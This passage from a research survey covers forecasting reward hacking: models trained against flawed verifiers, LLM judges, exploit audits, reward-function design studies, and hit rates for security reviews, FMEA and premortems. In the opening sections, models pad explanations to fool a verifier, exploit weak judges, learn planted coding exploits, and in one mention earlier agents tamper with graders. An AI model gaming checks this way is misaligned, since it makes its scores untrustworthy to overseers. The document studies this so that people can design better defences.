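A perfect verifier has an error of 0, and one that ranks at random has an error of 0.5. The researchers also recorded whether each verifier overrated or underrated the texts on average. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier. The model's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Verifier | Selection error | Average bias | True score after training |
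|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.871 |
| Rewards citing enough features to settle the decision | 0.21 | Overrates | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rewards only the right decision | 0.45 | Overrates | 0.714 |
| Misreads each citation with 15% probability | 0.19 | Underrates | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Language model judge | 0.09 | Underrates | 0.865 |

The verifier in the second row has an obvious loophole, because an explanation that cites every feature always passes. The model exploited it by padding its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly all the model's answers the same full score, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

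A simple formula fitted these results. Let s be the selection error and u the share of training steps in which the answers to a prompt received different scores. The loss in true score, compared with exact training, was roughly

β × s × u,

with β = 1.81 for verifiers that overrate and 0.77 for those that underrate. For one run with the second verifier, s = 0.209 and u = 0.547, so the formula gives a loss of 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. But Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula to these same runs, and carried out the audit behind it after the runs had finished. They had predicted the padding before training, but did not timestamp that prediction.

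Their replications are better evidence. They committed seven timestamped sets of predictions before training two small models with different software, although they amended two of the sets after seeing some data. Of the 16 predictions they could score on their main list, nine held, six failed, and one held only if small differences count as noise. They could not score the predictions about a larger model because it did not fit on their hardware. The tally is only a rough guide, because two pairs of predictions were contradictory, so at least one prediction in each pair had to fail.

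The predictions that held were mostly about which verifiers would do harm. The verifier that encouraged padding lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, in seven of them by more than two standard errors. Predictions about the amount of harm were inaccurate. In the first replication, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for this verifier, and the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested several explanations for why losses were smaller than predicted, and none worked.

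This audit uses an exact true score, which few designers have. But it needs that score only for the prepared texts, so a designer without one could write pairs of answers in which one is obviously better and check whether the verifier scores the better one higher.

### Forecasts from a model's own answers

Another way to forecast is to sample answers from the model before training and see which wrong ones the verifier accepts. Zhang ran this audit on the leaky MBPP tests, drawing 16 answers per problem and recording the share of passing answers that failed a much larger set of extra tests. This share predicted where wrong programs would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On the problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. The correlations for two other small models were 0.81 and 0.70. The audit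 located the leaks well, but those leaks did little measurable harm in the training experiment.

Lyu and colleagues also used their exposure measure to forecast whether a model would learn to exploit a judge at all. In their main runs, models did not learn to use any pattern that would initially have earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per training step. When they applied this threshold to three other judges, it predicted the outcome correctly in eight of nine runs.

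A high exposure was not sufficient, because the exploits took hold only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, an accepted answer receives a weight of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

This is about 1.9 when q = 0.2 and 0.7 when q = 0.65, so an exploit gains more from each success when few other answers pass. The forecast also covers only the first exploit. In some runs, another pattern later replaced it, and the judge accepted that pattern more often.

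The research group EleutherAI tried to forecast exploits from the early stages of training. It built a set of coding problems with 26 kinds of planted exploit, expecting reinforcement learning to teach models to use them. *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned this very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests. The presence of a loophole therefore poorly predicted whether models would learn to exploit it during training.

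For the forecasts, EleutherAI fine-tuned an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of cheating and tested it on other kinds of exploit. To estimate the rate of cheating while it was still very rare, the researchers started the model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to exploits. They then scaled down each success according to how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. For example, if an opening leads to cheating 10% of the time, but the model is 10,000 times less likely to write it than the source of the text was, the estimate is one in 100,000.

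The estimates were far too low at first. At the earliest checkpoint, the method estimated about three cheats per billion attempts, while direct sampling found about three per 10,000. One reason is that most early cheats looked accidental. Of 56 that the researchers examined at a slightly later stage, 35 had no word such as "exploit" or "bypass" in their reasoning.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. After two checkpoints, the trend almost separated the exploits that later exceeded a 10% rate from those that did not, and after three it separated them perfectly. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not exceed 10% came from models that had never trained on cheating. EleutherAI considers the test too easy and says the method needs trials in real reinforcement learning.

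### Does an automated attack count as prediction?

An automated attacker is itself an optimizer, because it generates candidates and keeps those that earn the reward. A critic can therefore object that these tools run a small search before the large one, and that their results are not evidence of whether anyone can find loopholes by reasoning about a design.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. On the Astropy task, the model that made the single repair had the verifier's code and a collection of successful attacks, but did not fix the flaw that the loop's attacker later exploited. The forecasts based on sampled answers need a model to produce the bad answers first. Deng and colleagues nearly doubled the time before hacks took over by choosing a better order of training problems, but their simulator also needed earlier training runs.

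Other results suggest that reasoning about the design did contribute. The attacker had only three attempts per round, too few to succeed by blind trial and error. The loop lowered Opus 5's success rate from 96.1% to 63.1% with the verifier's code, but only to 91.2% without it. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a model reading the verifier and working out where it was weak. The comparison is not quite fair, since the loop without the code cost only about a third as much, probably because it stopped earlier when its attacks failed.

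Separation and probe audits come closer to pure design review. Separation requires no attack on the task, and it more than halved Opus 5's unaided success, but people had learned to isolate graders partly because earlier agents tampered with them. The probe audit exposed the padding loophole because the researchers had thought to include a padded explanation. It would miss any kind of bad answer that its designers had not imagined.

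Measuring foresight requires separating the flaws an attacker finds by reading the code from those it finds by trying exploits, though the distinction hardly matters to a designer who only wants a sound verifier. The attacker that Zeng and colleagues used could do both within the same attempt, so their results don't give a hit rate for reading alone. A researcher could measure that rate by having a model list a verifier's flaws before it runs anything, then comparing the list with the flaws that later attacks exploit.

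## Experts reviewing and designing reward functions

In reinforcement learning, the reward function is often a formula with only a few terms. A reviewer can read all of it and work out by hand what behavior it rewards, so it should be easier to check than a large test suite. A few studies have measured how well experts do this, mostly on small simulated tasks.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

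In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, usually with help from the original researchers. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four means the reward has a problem, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

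| Check | Sign of trouble | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, and not just for results | 13 of 19, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying put even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| Learnable loophole | A trained car keeps misbehaving in a way that the reward encourages | 1 noted |
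| Missing attribute | The reward leaves out something important, such as passenger comfort | No count |
| Redundant attribute | Two terms measure the same result | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until their agent did well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

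Reward shaping is extra reward meant to guide learning. Some shaping methods are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox's team examined closely had that guarantee.

The preference check takes only a little arithmetic. One of the rewards, published with the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck and 2 points if the car ends up entirely in the opposite lane. Suppose a car on a one-kilometre trip reaches 60 km/h, then swerves into the opposite lane and crashes halfway. It scores

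500 + 0.05 × 60 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501.

The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for moving it 0.02 millimetres. A parked car scores 0, so driving and then crashing scores higher than staying parked.

A safe trip would score 1,003, so an agent that can drive safely still earns more by doing so. The flaw matters most for an agent that can't yet complete the trip, so a weaker optimizer could do more damage with this reward than a stronger one.

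The risk check asks how often a car may crash before staying put scores higher. Another of the rewards, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 points per time step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues estimate that a safe crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. If p is the chance of crossing safely, driving and waiting score the same when

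0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore scores higher than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than 16.5% of its attempts. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, that allows a crash roughly every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine rewards allows one about every kilometre. By the researchers' estimate, drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

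A designer might worry that a heavy crash penalty would teach an untrained agent never to move. To avoid this, Knox's team suggests starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper value. The team's figures need some caution because one of the nine rewards comes from a racing game, and the calculations ignore the discounting of later rewards that nearly all the papers used in training.

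This study looked for flaws in finished reward functions but did not train agents to see which flaws they would exploit, so its failure counts are weak evidence of how often exploitation happens. The only learned loophole it noted was in the racing game, whose designers had already reported it. Their reward function favored staying near the middle of the track, so the car did not take the best line. The researchers suspect that trial and error had already removed the more blatant loopholes.

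### Thirty people design a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design a reward. The participants were 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. All had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth, so they were experts only in a fairly broad sense.

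Their task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry at any step unless it ate on the previous one, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The goal is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps as possible.

Each participant had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward, and had to train at least three agents in that time. The reward was four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have expressed the goal exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it, but 97% of participants added shaping.

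The researchers then computed the best possible policy under each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the real goal. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. In that second layout, 53% of participants had therefore submitted a reward that failed to express the task.

One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty. It earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of the nine steps back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, while staying at the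 water earns up to 0.3 per step.

The participant had ranked the four states sensibly but had not considered how the rewards would add up over time. This oversight was the most common cause of invalid rewards. While designing, 83% of participants weighed how good each state was, but only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

Testing could also miss the problem. The food and water moved each time a participant trained a new agent, and a third of the possible layouts put them in opposite corners, which was the harder case. Someone who trained only three agents had a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout.

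Booth's team also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learning algorithm but not others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 (68%) had an earlier reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant dropped a reward that produced about 138,000 hunger-free steps with one algorithm for a reward that produced about 1,000. The test is harsh because participants had been asked for the best combination of reward, algorithm and settings, and the researchers replaced the algorithm and settings.

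A separate experiment gives stronger evidence of overfitting. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards with one algorithm, varying its learning rate or its discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. They then ranked the rewards by performance under each setting. Agreement between the rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. A trial run with one learner is therefore a poor guide to how well another will do with the same reward.

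Booth and colleagues found all these flaws afterwards and did not ask participants to predict any. But their check for invalid rewards used the best possible policy, so it shows what a strong enough optimizer would do with those rewards.

### Judging a reward without training an agent

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, came closer to testing foresight. They showed 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The rewards were ones that Booth's participants had written, along with rescaled versions of them. The practitioners also saw 12 example runs, ranked from best to worst, and had to choose the reward that better matched the ranking. The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the real task.

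Given only the rewards and the ranked runs, the practitioners picked the better reward 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three got every choice right, but 55% did no better than chance. The practitioners chose without training an agent, so this tests whether they could predict which reward would work better, but not whether they could predict what an agent would do wrong under the other one.

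Accuracy rose to 93% when the researchers also showed how closely each reward agreed with the ranking. Their measure, the trajectory alignment coefficient, compares examples in pairs. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

In their driving example, a reward function gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes 10% of the time scores 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above staying parked, although most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward ranking differs from the human ranking on only this one of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

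The jump to 93% suggests that comparing a reward with a few ranked examples works better than reading the formula. It is not evidence of better foresight, because the researchers had generated the ranking from the real goal, and the coefficient therefore contained much of the answer.

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft, again without training any agents. They all saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences, and could check how their reward scored each clip. Six also saw the alignment coefficient.

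Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group of five without it, where the standard error was also 20 points. If that error was calculated across participants, about one of the five rewards must have worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. The groups are very small, but most people who could inspect every term and check it against examples still produced a reward that failed in training.

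### A tool that proposes test situations

The participants in Booth's study could miss a flaw because they never saw the layout that exposed it. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a tool that looks for situations that expose such flaws. In the paper's simulator, a car has to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The designer weights six features of the car's driving, such as speed and distance from other cars.

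The tool treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights, because a reward that works in the situations tested so far may fail elsewhere. It assumes that

P(chosen weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × R),

where R is how good the resulting driving is, by the true weights, in the situations the designer considered. The constant β is larger for a more reliable designer. The tool keeps 500 plausible sets of true weights and samples 64 new situations. It then proposes the one that it expects to narrow down the plausible weights the most. The designer watches how the car drives there under the current reward and revises the weights.

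He and Dragan tested this with 14 robotics experts from their university. They compared the tool with two other ways of choosing situations, picking them at random and picking those where cars and cones were closest. Four design rounds, three methods and three random seeds gave 36 designs. They counted seven kinds of violation in situations held back from the design process: driving too fast, driving too slowly, uncomfortable steering or acceleration, hitting a car, hitting an object, leaving the road, and entering the wrong lane.

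Rewards designed with the tool led to the fewest violations on average. The paper shows the averages for the three methods only in a chart, without the figures or a significance test. In a separate experiment with simulated designers, where the true reward was known, the tool's advantage over both alternatives was statistically significant.

The situations with the closest cars and cones were often less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. The tool sometimes found failures on fairly empty roads. In several cases that experts rated as clear failures, the car broke none of the seven rules, and in some it narrowly avoided a collision. A reviewer checking only for broken rules would have missed these cases.

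In this study, the tool picked out situations where the reward might fail before the failures appeared, but the expert had to work out how it would fail. He and Dragan don't report what share of the flaws the tool found. The car was controlled by a program that planned ten time steps ahead, so no trained agent could exploit the remaining flaws.

### Has anyone listed reward hacks in advance?

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people or language models to list likely reward hacks before training, then scored the lists against what the trained model did. The closest work uses formulas or simulators to predict reward hacking, and it starts from hacks researchers already know about.

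Lyu and colleagues, whose exposure measure predicted which known pattern a model would exploit first, also tested a shortcut that a human reviewer might take, trusting the more accurate judge, and found that it worked badly. On hard problems, models exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. Across their core runs, the researchers measured how well judge accuracy and exposure each separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, accuracy scored 0.38 and exposure scored 0.97.

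According to Deng and colleagues, many researchers already suspected that sampling more answers per prompt makes hacking start sooner, and the *SimHack* runs confirmed that it does. Nobody recorded this belief as a forecast, so it can't be used to calculate a hit rate.

Hungry Thirsty would suit a direct test of whether reviewers can predict loopholes, because a computer can work out the best policy for any reward. A researcher could show reviewers a mix of sound and flawed rewards, ask them to describe what an agent would do under each, and compare their answers with the computed policies. Including sound rewards would also show how often reviewers raise false alarms.

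## Security review, failure analysis and premortems: measured hit rates

Researchers in software security, interface design and hospital safety have measured how well reviewers find flaws. They asked people to list the flaws in a design, then compared each list with either a set of flaws that experts had compiled or a record of what had gone wrong in practice.

### Known vulnerabilities in a web application

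In one test of security code review, researchers hired 30 developers to examine by hand a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a web page to run a hostile script in other users' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. In SQL injection, the database executes commands an attacker typed into a form.

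None of the developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may find more real ones partly because they are more willing to call something a flaw.

Telling reviewers what to look for helps, but some still miss it. In another code-review experiment, many developers who had missed a flaw in how a program checked its input found it after a warning that it was there, but sixty participants still could not.

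### Threat modelling with a checklist

Threat modelling starts earlier, from a system's design. In Microsoft's version, STRIDE, reviewers consider six kinds of threat: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action afterwards), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

The reviewers first diagram the system's users, processes and data stores, and the data flows between them. They then use a table to look up which of STRIDE's six kinds of threat apply to each type of element. A user, for example, is open to spoofing and repudiation, while a process is open to all six. For each combination of element type and threat, STRIDE supplies a tree of more specific threats, and the reviewers discard those that their assumptions about the system rule out. Finally, they write down how each remaining attack would work.

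Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested this on 57 master's students over three years in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers that had no security controls yet. Two security experts decided which threats in the STRIDE catalogue applied to the system, then marked each team's report independently.

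The average team found 21.1 real threats, missed 38.7 and reported 4.9 false ones. Averaged over the teams, 81% of the reported threats were real, but the hit rate, the share of real threats that a team found, was only 36%. The median hit rate was lower, about 26%. One team pulled up the average by finding 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its analysis. It also reported the most false threats, 15, although its share of correct reports was close to the average.

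Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more real threats. The students rated the steps as easy or normal in difficulty and seemed unaware of how much they had missed. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version with login and access controls. Their hit rate was 31%, and 76% of their reports were correct.

The students overlooked most of the applicable threats even though the catalogue in front of them listed every one. Scandariato and colleagues found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting, and suspected that the number of threats had overwhelmed the students. The catalogue's trees contain up to 16 specific threats for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.

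The marking scheme also counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue, so a team would have earned no credit for thinking of a new kind of attack. The study therefore measured how thoroughly people apply a list of known threats.

When reviewers consider risk can affect which threats they find. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two threat analysis techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished earlier. Both groups found high-priority threats at a similar pace, so the first group's extra time may explain part of the difference.

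### Pooling several reviewers

If one reviewer misses most flaws, adding more reviewers is an obvious remedy. The best data on this come from heuristic evaluation, in which people judge a user interface against a few principles such as "be consistent" and "prevent errors".

Nielsen and Molich (1990, *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*) ran four experiments in which people who were not usability experts each wrote a report on an interface's problems. The researchers gave credit even for incomplete descriptions.

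| Interface | Reviewers | Known problems | Average share found by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen information service | 37 students | 52 | 51% |
| Design for a telephone subscriber search | 77 magazine readers, mostly computer professionals | 30 | 38% |
| Telephone banking | 34 students | 48 | 26% |
| Bus information by telephone | The same 34 students | 34 | 20% |

The researchers saw few false alarms but did not formally count them. In their experience, usually only one reviewer raised a given false alarm, so colleagues could persuade that reviewer to drop it.

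Reviewers who did well overall sometimes missed easy problems, and weak reviewers sometimes found hard ones. Good reviewers were also hard to identify in advance. Among the students who reviewed both telephone systems, scores on one explained only a third of the variation in scores on the other (R² = 0.33). Because reviewers missed different problems, combining their lists helped a lot. Nielsen and Molich estimated that five reviewers together would find about two-thirds of the known problems.

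Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, turned this into a formula. Suppose each reviewer has a chance λ of finding a given problem, independently of the others. As with an optimizer that tries many candidates, the share of problems that at least one of i reviewers finds is

1 − (1 − λ)^i.

Nielsen and Landauer fitted this formula to data from 11 studies, some of which observed users instead of asking reviewers. The fitted λ ranged from 0.12 to 0.58 and averaged 0.31. At the average value, five reviewers find about 84% of the problems (1 − 0.69⁵). At the lowest value, they find only 47%.

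The formula fails if all the reviewers have the same blind spot. Suppose nobody can see 30% of the flaws, perhaps because all the reviewers had the same training, but each reviewer still finds 31% of the total. Each then finds a visible flaw with chance 0.31/0.7, or about 0.44, and i reviewers together find

0.7 × (1 − 0.56^i)

of all the flaws.

| Number of reviewers | Found if reviewers are independent | Found if 30% of flaws are invisible to all |
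|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 67% | 58% |
| 5 | 84% | 66% |
| 10 | 98% | 70% |

A single reviewer's score is the same in both columns, so it does not reveal the blind spot. Adding reviewers never raises the second column above 70%.

The pooled results from the four interface experiments were also lower than they would be if reviewers found problems independently. With each interface's own single-reviewer rate as λ, the formula predicts that five reviewers will find 67% to 97% of the problems, depending on the interface, with an average of 83%. In the experiments, they found about two-thirds.

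Some problems were much harder to notice than others, which is enough to explain this gap without a shared blind spot. In the subscriber search, 95% of reviewers noticed that the system erased the telephone number the user had just typed. In the bus system, only 12% noticed that callers had to know the company's internal departments to find certain information. An average λ hides such differences, just as an average success rate hides differences in difficulty among mathematics problems.

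Nielsen and Landauer's fits look better because they also estimate the total number of problems from the data. But for the subscriber search, the best fit put the total at 26 problems, although reviewers had already found 30. Nielsen and Landauer acknowledge that their model tends to underestimate the total and ignores likely correlations between problems, so a designer who used it to decide when to stop reviewing could stop too soon.

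Expertise made a large difference. On another telephone banking system, a single reviewer without usability training found 22% of the known problems on average, while a usability specialist found 41%. Specialists who also knew that kind of interface found 60%. By the simple formula, about four untrained reviewers would match one specialist with both skills.

All these percentages are shares of known problems. Nielsen and Molich drafted each answer key themselves, then added problems that they had missed but their reviewers had found. Problems that everyone missed are not counted, so the true hit rates could be lower.

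### Failure analysis compared with real incidents

Records of what later went wrong can reveal such blind spots. Hospitals keep such records, and many also use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method that aerospace and car companies used first. A team from several professions maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail. The team scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores to set priorities.

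*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) tested the method at two English teaching hospitals. Two teams separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams agreed on the main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how much the teams missed. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If the teams' findings were independent, the second team probably found about 34% of all failures, so its own 50 imply a total of about 147. The two lists together contain 83 different failures, or 56% of that total. If the teams tended to miss the same failures, the true total is higher and the share lower.

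Shebl and colleagues then looked up three years of incidents in the hospitals' reporting system. Of the 22 within the scope of the analysis, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff had failed to give, which was the most common kind of incident on record but which neither team had listed.

Two studies made similar comparisons in radiotherapy. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) examined the planning of a precisely targeted form of treatment. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) examined lung treatment at an English cancer centre, where a team of seven completed the analysis in about 30 staff-hours.

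| Process | Recorded incidents | Of a type on the list | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two antibiotics (Shebl and colleagues) | 22 | 13 | 59% |
| Targeted radiotherapy planning (Yang and colleagues) | 33 | 20 | 61% |
| Lung radiotherapy (Gilmore and Rowbottom) | 38 | 25 | 66% |

Yang and colleagues report that the analysis failed to identify 17% of failures, a much lower miss rate than the table implies. They divide the 13 missed incidents by a combined list of 76 possible failures, including 43 that the team had thought of but nobody had recorded. The team missed 39% of the 33 incidents that happened.

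They also found that the missed events scored lower for severity than the ones the team had listed. This is somewhat reassuring, but *Validating FMEA Against Incident Learning Data* (2014), an earlier conference abstract on the same work, notes that three of the 13 were rated severe or critical in the incident system.

None of the three studies cleanly tests prediction. The antibiotic incidents came from the years before the analysis, Yang's team used historical reports, and Gilmore and Rowbottom's team was reviewing a service that was already running. Team members may have remembered some of the incidents, which would raise the hit rate. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a better order, in which the analysis comes first and a safety officer compares new incident reports with it. The officer also has to catch reports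 that staff wrongly describe as missing from the analysis.

### What the hospital teams overlooked

The omitted doses look like a blind spot shared by both antibiotic teams, but one example is weak evidence. If each team independently had a 34% chance of listing any given failure, both would miss it 44% of the time.

The lung radiotherapy team, at a different hospital, also overlooked this sort of failure. Of the 13 incidents it did not predict, six were delays, three were problems with appointment times and two were scans that staff had failed to take. Gilmore and Rowbottom write that the team had concentrated on incorrect actions and had not considered delays or inaction. They suspect that the scoring system encourages this, because the harm from a delay is often hard to quantify. They suggest asking what ensures that each step happens.

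Chemical engineers ask a similar question in a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team divides a process plant into sections and combines guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature. "No flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, prompts the team to ask what could cause it and what would happen next. In a hospital, the word "no" would directly prompt a team to consider omitted doses.

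Guide words could help in the same way with some loopholes. For example, "no output" would have suggested the empty list that GenProg used to pass a sorting program's tests. It is harder to see which guide word would suggest a C compiler that recognises the test programs and returns stored answers. The method helps a team cover the possibilities in its grid, but someone still has to think of causes and consequences.

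### False alarms and priorities in failure analysis

False alarms are hard to measure in this kind of work. Of the 63 possible failures that Yang's team listed, 43 matched no recorded incident. Some of those may be rare failures that haven't happened yet, and staff may have seen others and not reported them.

The hit rate also depends on how finely a team divides up the failures. Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, reviewed 62 studies, three-quarters of which used FMEA. The FMEA lists for radiosurgery alone ranged from 99 to 409 failures. Broad entries match incidents more easily. Gilmore and Rowbottom's team used a single entry for any treatment plan that the machine can't deliver, whatever the cause, and five of the team's entries accounted for 18 of the 25 predicted incidents.

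Reviewers must also judge how much each flaw matters, and the hospital teams had trouble with this. The antibiotic teams expected most of the listed failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The real frequency is uncertain because staff don't report every incident.

Multiplying the scores makes the priorities less reliable still. In the lung study, treating the wrong patient scored 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 2 for difficulty of detection, so its priority number was

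10 × 2 × 2 = 40.

Coaching a patient to control their breathing when this was unnecessary scored 5, 8 and 10, which multiply to 400. The team's ranking therefore put treating the wrong patient 31st out of 36 failures. Shebl and colleagues explain that the scores only put failures in order. A severity of 10 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 5, so multiplying the scores gives a number with no clear meaning.

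Lyu and colleagues used an exposure measure to predict reward hacking. It is also a product, but the result has a clear meaning because it multiplies two measured rates.

### Premortems

In a premortem, a team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. The team then combines the lists and revises the plan.

The research most often linked to premortems measures explanation length and confidence, not hit rates. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they treated it as certain. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem itself and found that it lowered people's confidence in a plan. Either effect could be useful without making anyone better at predicting what will go wrong.

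Suppose a plan has five real weaknesses. One team uses ordinary criticism and lists ten reasons the plan could fail, three of which are real. Another team holds a premortem and lists 15, of which three are also real. The second team produced 50% more reasons, but each team found three of the five weaknesses, a hit rate of 60%, and the second raised 12 false alarms, compared with the first team's seven. The second team may also have become less confident in its plan, which is an improvement only if it was overconfident before.

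To measure how well premortems predict failures, a researcher could randomly assign teams to a premortem or to ordinary criticism and seal their lists of expected problems. After the projects had run, someone who did not know which method each team had used could compare the lists with what went wrong. This would take years for most business plans, but for a reward function or a set of tests, the researcher could run an optimizer and have much of the answer within days.

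### Why the hit rates may not carry over to optimizers

Most of these reviewers were looking for familiar kinds of flaw. The web application contained three standard vulnerabilities, and the STRIDE answer key came from a published catalogue. Optimizers sometimes use loopholes that are not on any such list, as when Charles Ofria's digital organisms evolved to stop replicating whenever they received the inputs of his test environment. The measured hit rates are weak evidence of whether a reviewer would have foreseen that loophole.

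STRIDE reviewers imagine an intelligent adversary, but nobody attacked the publishing system afterwards to find out which of the overlooked threats mattered. The hospital studies include real events, but mostly accidents. Staff who skip doses aren't doing it for a reward, and they don't skip more once the hospital has fixed its other problems.

An optimizer shifts towards whatever loophole remains, as the models trained by Beigi and colleagues did when the researchers closed two of three loopholes. An incomplete review therefore protects less against an optimizer than against accidents. Suppose a verifier has ten loopholes, and five reviewers together have an 84% chance of finding each one, independently. They will find 8.4 on average. If the loopholes caused accidents at equal rates, fixing those would prevent 84% of the accidents. But the reviewers will find all ten only 17% of the time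 (0.84¹⁰), so in five cases out of six the optimizer still has at least one to exploit.

The number of attempts also changes which flaws are worth a reviewer's time. An interface designer can reasonably ignore a problem that affects one use in a million, but a search of a million candidates will probably hit a loophole that rare.
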